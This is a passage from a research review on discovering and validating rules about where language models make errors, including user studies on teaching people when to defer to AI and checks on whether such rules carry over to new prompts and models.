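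*Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2026) adds another safeguard to the search for differences between two versions of a model. One language model reads some of the responses and proposes a difference. A second model is given that proposal and a response to a held-out prompt, and judges which version the response fits better without being told which one wrote it. When the researchers gave one version a hidden persona, the validated proposals identified it in every run. When they compared a model before and after an edit to its knowledge, only about 41 of 135 proposals passed this check on one set of prompts.

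One precaution when testing an error rule is to decide which questions fit its description before looking at which ones the model got wrong. A judge who knows the results may read the description loosely for questions the model got wrong and strictly for those it got right. The rule would then seem more accurate than it will be for a user, who has to decide whether a question fits before seeing the answer.

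### Groups that make sense but mislead

*Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023) tested whether people draw correct conclusions from the groups that search algorithms find. The model recognised objects in photographs, and an error meant that it had missed an object, such as a giraffe. Fifteen computer science students saw groups of 20 photographs and described in words where the model did badly. Two algorithms, Domino and the similar PlaneSpot, produced 40 of the groups, and the other 20 groups were random selections of the model's errors. Three students described each group, which gave 180 descriptions.

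The researchers then searched for photographs that matched each description and measured the model's accuracy on them. They counted a description as correct if accuracy was at least 20 points lower than on typical photographs of the same object. They found enough photographs to check 136 of the descriptions.

| Source of the photographs | Correct descriptions |
|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% |
| PlaneSpot | 49% |
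| Domino | 73% |
| All | 51% |

Domino clearly helped, but more than a quarter of the descriptions based on its groups were still wrong. PlaneSpot's lead over random errors was so small that it could be due to chance.

Johnson and colleagues found no sign that a group is more useful if its examples have something obvious in common, although many researchers had assumed this. Students' descriptions that fitted at least 15 of the 20 photographs were correct 60% of the time, compared with 61% for all the descriptions of groups from the two algorithms.

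The likely reason is that the algorithms look for groups with many errors. A model may recognise most giraffes standing near people, but an algorithm can still collect photographs of the ones the model missed. Anyone who sees these photographs will notice the people and wrongly conclude that they cause the errors.

The three students also gave equivalent descriptions for only 25% of the algorithms' groups, and three different descriptions for 30%. They agreed about one group of "broccoli on pizza", but for many others the rule would have depended on who wrote it.

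Whether a description was judged correct also depended on how the researchers chose photographs for the check. They used a program that ranks photographs by how well they match a text, and it favoured clear, typical views. The model recognised 88% of the broccoli in the 100 highest-ranked photographs, but only 58% in all the photographs of broccoli. When Johnson and colleagues instead compared each group with all the photographs of the object, the share of correct descriptions fell from 51% to 37%. When they also changed the ranking method, it rose to 68%. Domino came first every time, so the comparison between algorithms is more reliable than any of the percentages. For a chat assistant, a rule about fractions may likewise pass or fail depending on whether the test uses textbook exercises or questions that people actually ask.

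### Disagreement about the kind of mistake

Systems such as ErrorMap describe how an answer went wrong, which requires more judgement than marking it right or wrong. Beesetty (2026), in *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason*, examined how reliable such labels are. He gave 12 models mathematical word problems in 11 languages and had Claude Sonnet 5 look for several types of failure in their answers. In "compositional collapse", a model notices a necessary part of the problem and then drops or misuses it. In "reasoning drift", the early steps are right but a later error makes the rest wrong.

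Beesetty's program gave each failure the first label that fitted, starting with collapse, and collapse came out as the most common failure in every model. But 50.1% of the failures showed evidence of more than one type, and when he tried every label order that could make a difference, collapse's share of the failures ranged from 26.4% to 76.4%. ErrorMap labels only the first major error, which is a similar choice, and a different one might change the shares it reports.

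Beesetty also asked native speakers to judge 179 of the answers. He measured their agreement with Claude using Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here p_o is the observed rate of agreement and p_e is the rate expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Kappa was 0.932 for whether an answer was correct. The people and Claude agreed 50.7% of the time on whether a wrong answer showed collapse, and the rate expected by chance was 45.7%, so kappa was 0.093.

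The category seems clear enough to use. When a second group of native speakers judged the same wrong answers, kappa between the two groups was 0.659, leaving out cases that the second group found unclear. Beesetty then gave Claude the instructions he had written for people, which had a narrower definition, an example and a single yes-or-no question. Its agreement with the second group rose to 0.636. The original prompt, which told Claude to look for evidence of every type of failure, seems to have caused most of Claude's disagreement with people. A second language model would not have been a good substitute for the people, because two models can agree with each other even when the measure is poor. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, working from the original prompt, agreed with Claude more than with either group of people.

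### Faults in the questions

Claude found collapse 1.81 times as often as the first group of native speakers. Beesetty traced much of the difference to one set of questions, which included two problems about the percentage of puppies that have spots. In English, one owner's dogs each have "13 puppies with spots". The Bengali and Chinese translations left out the spots. The answer key for one of the problems gave 89%, but the translated text supported 11%, which the models working in Bengali typically gave. All 12 models scored 0% on these problems in both languages. Claude, which had the answer key, often called this a failure of reasoning. Outside this set of questions, it found collapse only 1.17 times as often as the native speakers.

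Bengali appeared nowhere else in the study, so a search through the pooled results would have found an error rate of 100% on mathematics problems in Bengali, and might have produced a rule against using these models for them. Neither a permutation test nor a holdout set would have exposed the mistake, because the held-back results would come from the same two faulty problems. Beesetty found the fault by reading the questions on which people and Claude disagreed. He had also compared the numbers across translations, which revealed other faults but not this one, because every number was intact.

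Untranslated benchmarks can also contain faulty questions. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes statistical methods for flagging suspicious questions, which helped experts find invalid ones in nine benchmarks. In a test on GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, no single method found all the invalid questions. A very high error rate is therefore a reason to read the questions and the answer key before writing a rule. GPT-4o's score of 0% on simultaneous equations deserves that check, especially since the model tended to use decimal approximations there. If the marking accepted only exact fractions, some of the answers marked wrong might have satisfied a user.

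## Teaching the rules to people: the question-answering experiments

Even a true rule helps users only if they remember it, recognise the questions it covers, and have a better way to answer those questions than asking the model. Researchers have run only a few experiments on whether people manage this.

### Lessons that people wrote themselves

In *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2021) used HotpotQA, a collection of questions that require combining facts from two Wikipedia paragraphs. They first examined the errors of a leading HotpotQA system, but it had only a few small weak regions, which would have made it hard to check what people had learned, so they built a simulated model instead. They sorted the questions into 11 topics, including musicians, films and soccer, and made the model always right on some topics and always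 wrong on the others. Its wrong answers were plausible, such as an incorrect date for a question asking for a date.

Participants trained on nine questions, each from a different topic. For each one, they either answered it themselves or pressed a button to let the model answer, and then saw the correct answer and the model's. Next, they saw two similar questions, one from inside the region and one from just outside it, where the opposite advice applied, along with ten words typical of the region. Finally, they wrote a lesson in their own words. The right lesson was always that the model is good, or bad, at a certain topic. Their lessons stayed on the screen during the test.

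This training assumes that people generalise from remembered examples. If a new question is similar enough to one from the training, a person follows the lesson she drew from it, and otherwise she keeps her old habits. Mozannar and colleagues simulated learners who behave exactly this way and start out relying on the model too much. Without lessons, the learners' accuracy was 16.7 points below the best possible. After 30 lessons the gap was 6.4 points, or 9.7 points if the learners applied each lesson too widely or too narrowly.

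The real participants were 150 American crowd workers, 50 in each of three groups. One group had the training described above. Another had simpler training, which used a tool called LIME to highlight influential words in each question but did not show the similar questions or the typical words. The third had no training. Everyone then faced 15 new questions, and the model got seven of them right and eight wrong. The trained groups had to decide whether to use the model without seeing its answer, while the untrained group saw the answer first. The score, from 0 to 100, measures how closely the words of the final answer match those of the correct answer.

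| Group | All questions | Questions people answered themselves | Questions they left to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full training, all 50 people | 58.2 | 67.6 | 50.7 |
| Full training, 25 with accurate lessons | 62.8 | 73.9 | 53.4 |
| Full training, 25 with inaccurate lessons | 53.5 | 60.6 | 50.0 |
| LIME training | 52.9 | 56.9 | 48.1 |
| No training, model's answers visible | 57.6 | 57.6 | 57.8 |

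Only half of the people with full training wrote the right lessons. Another 14 wrote lessons that were too broad or too narrow, or that described the type of question. For example, one lesson was "AI is good at people", when the actual topic was a narrower group, such as musicians. The other 11 wrote something irrelevant. With LIME training, only 14 of the 50 got the lessons right. These results came from a model with perfectly clear-cut weaknesses. Real models get many questions right even in their weak regions, which should make the right lesson harder to find.

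The fully trained group did not score noticeably higher overall than the untrained group. The untrained group had the advantage of seeing the model's answers, so the comparison may hide some benefit of training. Mozannar and colleagues later described the result as a 5% improvement, but that figure matches the gap between the two kinds of training, not a gain over no training.

The 9-point difference between people who wrote accurate lessons and those who wrote inaccurate ones is statistically significant, and the researchers sorted the lessons without looking at the test scores. But people weren't randomly assigned to the two groups. Those who wrote accurate lessons also answered faster, and they may have been more careful or better at the task, so the experiment can't show that the lessons caused the higher scores.

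People with accurate lessons also made poor use of them. They had written down where the model failed and had their notes in front of them, but they still often gave it questions it would get wrong. The model was right on seven of the 15 questions, so someone who handed it questions at random would score about 47 on them. The people with accurate lessons scored 53.4, with a margin of error of 6.7 points. Someone who handed over all seven questions the model got right and no others, and answered 60% of the other eight correctly, would score 79 overall.

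One reason may be that pressing the button took less work than finding an answer in two paragraphs of text, and the crowd workers earned the same either way.

### Lessons with the rules supplied

Since half the participants had failed to write the right lessons, Mozannar and colleagues had a language model write them in their 2023 study. Training began with some practice and a "human-AI card", a short summary of what the model does, how it was trained, and how accurate it and people are. The card also listed groups of examples on which the model's accuracy was unusually high or low. Each lesson then covered one region in three steps:

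1. The participant answers a question from the region, with the model's answer on the screen.
2. She learns whether she was right and whether the model was.
3. She learns that the question belongs to a larger region, and sees its description, the advice for it, the accuracy of people and of the model there, and a gallery of examples.

At the end, she repeats the lessons whose questions she got wrong.

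The MMLU experiment covered 14 subjects. GPT-3.5 did significantly better than its average in five, significantly worse in five, and about average in four. Participants saw each question with GPT-3.5's answer and its one-sentence explanation. The search had found 12 regions, and the lessons covered the seven with the largest expected gains. Each participant then answered 15 test questions per condition.

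Some participants also received recommendations during the test. Whenever a question fell inside a region, the screen showed the region's description and advice next to the model's answer. The program matched questions to regions, so these participants didn't have to. Others saw the recommendations but had no lessons.

The researchers ran a similar experiment on spotting traffic lights in the blurred road photographs, with 50 participants per group, 20 photographs per test and ten regions.

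| Condition | MMLU accuracy | Traffic-light accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 72.9% | 79.0% |
| Person alone | 52.8% | 78.5% |
| Person with the model, no lessons | 75.0% | 77.2% |
| After lessons | 74.4% | 82.6% |
| After lessons, with recommendations | 73.7% | 79.9% |
| Recommendations only | 69.8% | 81.4% |

On MMLU, the lessons made no measurable difference to team accuracy. The margin of error is nearly 5 points either way, so the true effect could be anywhere from a loss of 5 points to a gain of 4. People's overall reliance on the model also barely changed. They pressed the "Use AI" button on 40.0% of questions without lessons and 40.6% after them.

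When people got recommendations without lessons, their accuracy was 5 points lower than with no recommendations at all, and they took six seconds longer per question. The drop in accuracy may be due to chance, since its p-value is 0.10 after adjustment for the number of comparisons. But there is no sign that telling people which rule applied to which question helped them.

On traffic lights, lessons raised accuracy by 5.4 points, with an adjusted p-value of 0.042. People also answered faster after the lessons and used the model on 25.5% of the photographs instead of 16.5%. This is the best result for team accuracy in any of these experiments, but it is unclear which part of the training was responsible.

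Another group in the traffic-light experiment practised on photographs from regions that Domino had found. They learned whether they and the model were right, but saw no descriptions or advice. Their accuracy was 80.4%, not significantly above the 77.2% of people without lessons. Mozannar and colleagues take this to suggest that the full lessons did more than make people familiar with the task. However, accuracy with the full lessons was only 2.2 points higher than with the simpler practice, well within the margin of error.

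The traffic-light descriptions were also much vaguer than the MMLU ones. If the descriptions were what helped people, the MMLU lessons should have worked better. On traffic lights, people probably learned mostly from the examples and feedback.

### Why the MMLU lessons made no difference

Mozannar and colleagues give two main explanations. GPT-3.5 was 20 points more accurate than people, so people would rarely benefit from ignoring it. Its explanations also often showed that it was unsure, and a reader who saw this would not need a rule to know to be careful. For one question, it wrote that it could not answer because the question did not specify which president.

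They also point out that the people without lessons had seen the human-AI card, which may be why they did at least as well as the model alone. The card could matter more than they suggest. In the traffic-light experiment, it listed the model's accuracy as 90% on photographs with more than five traffic lights and 62% on those with one to four. A card for MMLU would naturally list accuracy by subject, and the regions found there were mostly subjects too. So the people without lessons had probably read much of what the lessons taught. If so, the experiment compared two ways of teaching similar facts, and its result doesn't show that the facts were useless.

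A rough calculation also shows how little a warning can change team accuracy when people are not much better than the model. Suppose a share s of the questions falls under rules against using the model. The model gets a share p of those right, and the person gets a share q right by herself. If the lessons reduce the share of these questions on which she takes the model's answer by c, team accuracy changes by about

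$$\Delta A \approx s\,c\,(q-p)$$

Suppose, with invented but plausible numbers for the MMLU experiment, that the warnings cover the five weak subjects out of 14, where the model gets 50% right and people get 55%. If the lessons work very well and cut reliance on the model in those subjects from 80% of questions to 20%, team accuracy would rise by 5/14 × 0.6 × 0.05, or about 1 point. An experiment with a margin of error of nearly 5 points would almost certainly not detect this gain. If people were worse than the model even in its weak subjects, successful warnings would lower team accuracy.

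Rules in favour of using the model had more room to help, because people did much worse than GPT-3.5 overall. But the people without lessons already scored 75.0%, slightly above the model alone, so they must have been following the model's answers on most of the questions they couldn't answer themselves.

### Is team accuracy the right measure?

Stringham and colleagues argue that the MMLU experiment measured the wrong thing. A person may know that the model is likely to fail and still be unable to answer the question. Someone who knows nothing about machine learning and guesses among four options will get 25% right, while GPT-3.5 gets 43%. Even if she has learned the rule perfectly, she is still better off taking the model's answer. The lesson would not change the team's accuracy, although she now has a correct idea of what the model can do.

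They instead propose measuring error anticipation, which doesn't require people to answer the questions themselves. The idea has precedents, including a study cited by Mozannar and colleagues in which seven hand-picked examples made people better at detecting a model's failures on questions about images.

The objection to team accuracy is strongest for tests in which people's only alternative to the model is their own knowledge. Outside an experiment, someone who distrusts an answer about machine learning can open a textbook or ask a colleague. When Stringham and colleagues piloted their own study with crowd workers, some assumed they could use other resources. The researchers counted this as a failure to follow the instructions, even though most error rules are meant to encourage people to look elsewhere.

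Error anticipation has the opposite weakness because it doesn't measure what people do next. The HotpotQA participants with accurate lessons could state where the model failed but still let it answer many questions on those topics. A person can also anticipate an error, check the answer badly and accept it.

In *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, a review of how people handle AI errors, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) distinguish doubting an answer, checking it, and relying on it. They also distinguish trying to check from checking successfully. Nearly all the studies they reviewed measured reliance, but few measured doubt or checking directly. A better trial of error rules would measure all of these in the same people and give them another source to consult. Researchers could then tell whether a rule failed because people didn't recognise the danger, didn't act on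 it, or had no better answer available.

### The error-anticipation experiment

Stringham and colleagues repeated the MMLU study with their own measure. Each participant saw 20 multiple-choice questions and recorded whether they would use the model, would not, or were uncertain, and why. They then learned descriptions of the model's strengths and weaknesses, practised with feedback, and went through the same 20 questions again. The descriptions and most of the questions came from the earlier study. The researchers added five questions per set that matched none of the descriptions, to see whether people would apply the rules too widely.

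Scores rose for 18 of the 20 participants. The p-value is 0.0009, so luck alone is unlikely to explain this. The effect size, Cohen's d, is 0.88, so the average gain was almost as large as the typical spread in gains between participants. People without graduate training in computer science gained more (20 points) than those with it (11 points). But after the lessons, at least one participant scored only 25%.

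The design makes it hard to know what caused the improvement. No control group saw the questions twice without lessons in between. Participants received no feedback on the test questions, so they can't have memorised the answers, but thinking about the same questions again may have changed their minds. They also knew they had just been taught something and could guess that the researchers hoped they would apply it.

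The participants were doctoral students in language processing and their friends. Crowd workers in the six-person pilot had given nonsensical reasons and misunderstood the instructions. Even after rewriting the instructions, the researchers trusted only two of six responses. They recruited people they knew so that they could explain the task and answer questions. This probably gave cleaner data, but ordinary users won't have a researcher to explain what a rule means.

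The breakdown by subject raises a more specific problem.

| Subject | Score before lessons | Score after lessons |
|---|---|---|
| Global facts | 0.13 | 0.87 |
| Questions matching no description | 0.00 | 0.63 |
| Sociology | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Elementary mathematics | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| Logical fallacies | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| High school psychology | 0.47 | 0.73 |
| Public relations | 0.24 | 0.47 |
| Marketing | 0.50 | 0.67 |
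| Business ethics | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| High school government and politics | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| High school computer science | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Anatomy | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| High school statistics | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| Machine learning | 0.50 | 0.08 |
| Moral scenarios | 0.64 | 0.12 |

On questions that matched no description, people earned credit for recognising that none applied. They scored zero before the lessons, when they had no descriptions to compare the questions with. Their later score of 0.63 shows that they had learned what the descriptions covered, but it doesn't show that they could predict whether the model would be right.

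These questions may account for much of the overall improvement. If they made up five of the 20 questions in each test, the rise from 0 to 0.63 would add about 16 points to the average score. The average gain across all participants must lie between 11 and 20 points, the gains for people with and without graduate training in computer science. Comparing scores on only the other questions would test error anticipation better and might show a much smaller effect.

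There is still some evidence of real learning. Every subject in which scores rose, except business ethics, is named in the descriptions. The large gain on global facts is what one would expect if people had been surprised by how the model does on such questions and remembered it. But the experiment doesn't show that the choice of measure explains the difference from the earlier study. Stringham and colleagues did not measure their own participants' team accuracy, and those participants were a very different group of people.

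### When people apply a rule to the wrong questions

Moral scenarios had the largest drop. These questions describe someone's actions and ask whether the actions are morally wrong. None of the descriptions mentioned this type of question. Across all participants, people expected the model to fail on 16 of these questions before the lessons and on only three afterwards. Stringham and colleagues think that people matched the questions to the description "questions related to sociology", which came with the message that the model does well. That message was true for sociology, but the model was weak on moral scenarios.

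The same thing seems to have happened in the other direction with a description of questions "related to math and involving quantitative calculations", on which the model tends to fail. After the lessons, the number of statistics questions on which people expected the model to succeed fell from 16 to 10, and for machine learning it fell from 7 to 2.

It's less clear that people made a mistake here. Statistics questions usually involve quantitative calculations, so anyone who takes the rule literally will apply it to them. If the rule isn't meant to cover statistics, it is badly worded. For machine learning, it was reasonable to expect failure, since GPT-3.5 got most of the questions wrong. The score may have fallen to 0.08 more because of the few questions that happened to be in the test than because of what people had learned. The figures for moral scenarios are based on only 25 answers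 in each round, and those for other subjects probably on similar numbers.

By contrast, no description mentioned high school computer science or anything close to it, and the score there stayed at 0.33. The lessons did harm only where people could find a description that seemed to fit. So a rule that names a subject also needs a clear boundary, especially when the advice for a neighbouring subject is the opposite. The rule "Use the model for sociology, but not for judging whether an action is wrong" would probably have prevented most of the errors on moral scenarios.

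Training could also include more near misses (questions that seem to fit a description but don't). The HotpotQA training showed people a question from just outside each region, while the galleries in the later MMLU lessons contained only examples from inside the regions.

### Accurate warnings on the right questions

If unreliable descriptions and misapplied rules were the only obstacles, people should do well with accurate warnings that appear exactly when they apply. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera, Perer and Hong, 2023) tested this with 225 crowd workers. The tasks were telling genuine hotel reviews from fake ones, labeling satellite images, and identifying birds. Participants either worked alone, saw a simulated model's answers, or saw both the answers and hand-written warnings.

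Each participant judged 30 items. The model was right on 19 of the 20 ordinary items, two of the five items in one weak group, and one of the five in another. In the review task, the weak groups were reviews of fewer than 50 words and reviews with more than three exclamation marks. Warnings such as "the model is 20% accurate for this type of instance" appeared only on items from these groups.

On reviews and birds, people with the model and the warnings were more accurate than people working alone. The difference was not significant on satellite images, where people got about 90% right unaided. But the warnings did not significantly improve overall accuracy in any of the three tasks compared with seeing the model's answers without them. With about 25 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

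The warnings clearly helped with one pair of birds, the red-bellied and red-headed woodpeckers. People who saw only the model's answers did worse on this pair than people working alone, because they accepted the model's mistakes. The warnings prevented this. People could tell the two birds apart once they knew they had to look for themselves, and an error rule should be most useful in such cases.

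In the review task, the warnings made no difference to accuracy on the items that carried them. Cabrera and colleagues suggest that people didn't know whether to override the model even when they knew it was probably wrong. This resembles the argument that a warning can't help people who are unable to answer the question themselves. But the review task had only two possible answers, so people could have improved a great deal by reversing the model's answer, even with no ability to recognise a fake review. If the model is right on 20% of the reviews with warnings, reversing its answers gives 80% accuracy on them.

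They seem not to have drawn that conclusion, or not to have trusted it. They had also read that the model was 90% accurate overall, although it was right only 73% of the time on these 30 items. Accuracy in the group with warnings did rise by about 0.6 points per item during the review task, so people may need practice before they can use such information. It may also help to tell them what to do, for example "choose the opposite of the model's answer", instead of giving them a percentage to interpret.

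Blanchard and colleagues conclude that specific information about where a system fails looks more promising than general warnings, though the evidence is limited. For example, the standard notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how medical students used its diagnostic advice. Their review includes only one study of failure descriptions, by Cabrera and colleagues. Blanchard and colleagues report that the descriptions improved people's checking and reliance in all three tasks, but the study's results are weaker. On the items with warnings, people improved significantly only for the woodpeckers.

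Blanchard and colleagues also found no study that compared people's caution across kinds of content. An error rule depends on this difference, because it should make users more careful with the questions it covers but not with the rest. Both MMLU studies taught people about GPT-3.5, which is several generations old. There is no known trial of taught rules with a 2026 assistant, although someone may well have run one.

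## Whether a rule holds for new prompts and new models

A rule that passes every check still describes only how one model answered one set of questions. Users will apply it to their own questions and, soon, to a newer model.

### A rule's error rate depends on the mix of questions

Most rules cover several kinds of question, and the model does better on some kinds than on others. The rule's error rate is an average over these kinds, weighted by how often each occurs:

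$$P(\text{error}\mid\text{rule}) = \sum_s P(s\mid\text{rule})\; e_s$$

Here s is a kind of question, P(s | rule) is its share of the questions that fit the rule, and e_s is the model's error rate on it.

A hypothetical rule advises against using a model for elementary mathematics. The model gets 60% of word problems wrong, but only 5% of quick sums such as 47 + 38. On a benchmark where 80% of the questions are word problems and the rest are quick sums, the model's error rate on questions the rule covers is 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 5%, or 49%. People using a chat assistant ask a different mix of questions, so that figure may not apply to them.

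| Source of the questions | Word problems | Quick sums | Error rate | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | 80% | 20% | 49% | 0.96 |
| Chat | 10% | 90% | 10.5% | 0.12 |

The model is equally bad at word problems in both rows. But chat users who followed the rule would give up eight or nine right answers for every wrong one they avoided. The error ratio reaches 0.5, the usual minimum for a warning, only if word problems make up at least 52% of the questions. A holdout set would not reveal the problem, because it has the same mix of questions as the rest of the benchmark.

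A rule about word problems alone would have an error rate of 60% in both places. Whatever the mix, a rule's error rate lies between the lowest and the highest e_s, so a rule is safest when the model does about equally badly on everything the rule covers. EvalTree does not extract a node when the model does well on one of its larger children, which gives some protection, but only a limited amount because every further division leaves fewer questions in each part.

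Someone who knows the mix in chat can also recalculate the rate from the benchmark results, but the new figure may depend on very few questions. Suppose the benchmark had 80 word problems and 20 sums, and the model got one sum wrong. With so few sums, the true error rate on them could be from about 0.1% to 25%. Sums make up 90% of the questions in chat, so the rule's error rate there could be from 6% to 28%, even if the 60% error rate for word problems is exact.

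This calculation also assumes that the model does equally well on word problems from both sources. Problems that people write themselves may have a missing number, typing errors or three questions at once, which textbook problems rarely have. Only a test on real requests would show how much these differences affect the model's accuracy.

### Requests unlike anything in the benchmark

If a kind of request never occurs in the benchmark, no search can find that the model is bad at it, and users get no rule about it. MMLU, for example, does not directly test designing user interfaces, proofreading academic papers, balancing the rules of a game, planning events, or helping users with their own mental health. Zeng and colleagues included all five among the ten weaknesses they planted in an invented model's results on WildChat10K, a collection of real requests to ChatGPT.

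Suppose a set of rules covers 40% of a model's errors on a benchmark, but 70% of the errors in chat come from kinds of request that the benchmark lacks. Even if the rules also cover 40% of the remaining errors, they cover only 12% of all errors in chat. A user who has learned the rules may assume that the model is reliable wherever no rule applies, though nobody has tested it there.

### Weak areas on other people's questions

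Zeng and colleagues tested whether the weak areas that EvalTree finds in one collection are also weak in another. They took the weak areas of three models on MATH and looked at how the same models did on matching questions from CollegeMath, a separate benchmark. For open-ended requests, they used WildChat10K to find areas where Llama 3.2 3B seldom beat another small model, Gemma 2 2B, as judged by GPT-4o mini. They then compared the two models on the same kinds of requests from two other sets. ShareGPT10K has 10,000 requests from conversations that ChatGPT users had shared. The other set has 44,230 requests from Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two models gave the better response.

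Weak areas generally stayed weak on new questions. When the researchers used a stricter threshold for calling a node weak, performance on the matching new questions generally fell, as it had on held-out questions from the original collections. However, they warn against comparing accuracies on CollegeMath with the threshold set on MATH, because the two benchmarks differ too much. The results therefore suggest that the order of strong and weak areas carries over, but not the error rates. The order is enough to tell users where the model is weaker, but a rule against using it there also requires knowing how often it fails.

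The test on conversations was also fairly easy. All three collections came from people trying out chat assistants. WildChat10K and ShareGPT10K contained only opening requests, and the researchers had removed long exchanges. A model can also lose a comparison with another small model without giving a wrong answer.

Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, found a similar difference between order and level. They trained a small language model, Qwen3-8B, on a record of which MMLU questions eight models had answered correctly. Given a question and a model's answer, the trained model estimates the probability that the answer is right. They used AUC to measure how well it ranks answers. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

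On TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions it had not trained on, the predictor ranked answers as well as one trained on TriviaQA itself (AUC 0.896 versus 0.895). But its probabilities were off by 10.5 percentage points on average, compared with 2.3 for the predictor trained on TriviaQA. Adjusting them with 5% of the TriviaQA data, or roughly 700 answers, reduced the average error to 3.1 points.

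Error rules could probably be adjusted in a similar way. Someone using an existing rule in a new setting doesn't have to repeat the whole search. If she takes 100 of the users' own questions that fit the rule and marks the model's answers, she will know the model's error rate on such questions to within about 10 percentage points.

### Users choose what to ask

The mix of questions in chat also depends on what people think the model can do. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, express this in a formula. Let h(x | f) be the probability that people give question x to model f, and let t be 1 if the model's answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The model's accuracy in use is then

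$$\sum_x h(x\mid f)\; t(x, f(x))$$

A benchmark gives each question a fixed weight, but users choose what to ask a model based on what they think it can do. A better model can therefore do worse in practice. In the paper's example, one model can do only arithmetic, while another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. A user soon learns that the weaker model is good only for arithmetic, so she asks it nothing else and gets only right answers. The stronger model's success with multivariable calculus leads her to trust it with all mathematics. If she asks it equal numbers of the three kinds of question, a third of its answers will be wrong.

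To find out how people generalise, Vafa and colleagues asked them to estimate how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly. Participants then saw how a model had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The questions came from MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard, a set of tasks chosen to be difficult for language models. For most random pairs of questions, seeing one answer did not change people's expectations about the other, so the researchers increasingly looked for pairs that would. They collected 18,972 judgements in all and trained BERT, a small language model, to predict when people would change their minds. BERT achieved an AUC of 0.81, which suggests that people generalise in a fairly predictable way.

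Vafa and colleagues then used BERT to estimate what people would expect of eight models, and compared these expectations with the models' actual answers. When both kinds of mistaken expectation counted equally, GPT-4 had the best score, 0.569, against 0.466 for Alpaca 7B, a much weaker model. But GPT-4 came last, with 0.379 against Alpaca's 0.392, when the scores were calculated for a cautious user who would use a model only if she were at least 99% sure of its answer. They conclude that larger models can give people false confidence.

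The gap is too small to show much difference between the models. For the cautious user, the score almost entirely measures how much people doubted the model on questions it got wrong. The scores imply that people gave each of the eight models about a 61% to 63% chance of success on those questions. The estimates also came from BERT and 500 sampled pairs of questions, not from people judging these particular models. It seems safer to conclude that seeing one answer gave people little idea of where any of the models would fail.

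This is a good reason to teach error rules, but it also makes the rules' error rates hard to predict. In the invented example, a user who does quick sums in her head gives the model only word problems, so the model fails on 60% of her questions in elementary mathematics. Another user suspects that the model is bad at word problems and asks it only for sums, so the error rate for her is 5% and the rule would do harm.

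Teaching users the rule changes the mix of prompts again. Suppose people ask 50 word problems and 50 sums before the training, and the model gets 32.5% of them wrong. Afterwards they ask only five word problems but still 50 sums, and the error rate falls to 10%. Anyone who checked the rule against the new conversations would conclude that it was false, even though the training had worked. It would be fairer to run the model on requests collected before the training.

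### Subjects as a guide to new tasks

Many error rules name a subject, on the assumption that if a model does badly on some tasks in a subject, it will do badly on others. In *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction*, Ren, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2025) tested a similar assumption with tables of data from medicine, finance, social surveys and other fields. They described a row of a table in words, left out one column, and asked a model to predict something about the missing value, such as whether it was above the median. Leaving out different columns gave them 316 tasks from 31 datasets.

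GPT-4o mini had an AUC above 0.9 on some tasks and did no better than chance on others. Only 19% of the variation in its scores was between datasets, and for Llama 3.1 8B the figure was 13%. The rest was between tasks on the same dataset, so success on several tasks in a dataset was a poor guide to success on another task in that dataset.

Some of this variation arises because some columns are hard for anyone to predict. To allow for that, Ren and colleagues divided each score by that of XGBoost, a standard program they had trained on examples with the correct answers. The share of variation between datasets then rose to 53% for GPT-4o mini, so the model seems to be better at some subjects than others even after accounting for difficulty. But the 19% is more relevant to a user deciding whether to trust an answer, because she needs to know how likely it is to be wrong, whatever the reason.

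A question's subject may be a better guide to where a model errs on ordinary questions than on these predictions. People with identical records can have different outcomes, so even a perfect method would get some predictions wrong. On the ordinary questions in MMLU, GPT-3.5's accuracy did differ greatly between subjects. Still, the study is a reason to distrust a rule such as "do not use the model for medical questions" if only a few medical tasks support it.

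Asking a model how well it will do at a task is not a good substitute for a rule. Ren and colleagues found that a model's rating of its own skill was a comparatively unreliable guide to its performance. Xiao and colleagues found that models were generally no better at predicting their own success than an unrelated model was.

### Choosing a second benchmark

Another way to check a rule is to test it on a second benchmark, but some benchmarks expose a weakness much better than others. Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?*, studied models that answer a question by picking words from a passage. These models often learn shortcuts that work on many questions and fail on the rest, such as choosing words that appear in the passage near words from the question.

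All the models were trained on SQuAD. The researchers measured how much each model's accuracy fell on SQuAD questions where a shortcut did not work, and ranked the models by how little they relied on shortcuts. They then ranked the models by accuracy on other datasets and compared the rankings using Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones.

| Dataset used to rank the models | Correlation with the ranking by shortcuts |
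|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.81 |
| AdversarialQA | 0.76 |
| NewsQA | 0.75 |
| SQuAD (held-out questions) | 0.70 |
| SearchQA | 0.25 |
| NaturalQuestions | 0.09 |

Another table in the paper gives a slightly higher figure for TriviaQA, 0.87, but the contrast is clear either way. Testing on SearchQA and NaturalQuestions revealed less about the models' reliance on shortcuts than testing on additional SQuAD questions did. One reason may be that the same shortcuts work in other datasets. Models trained on TriviaQA or SearchQA relied on them about five times as much as a model trained on SQuAD. This can't be the whole explanation, because TriviaQA was also the best dataset for exposing that reliance.

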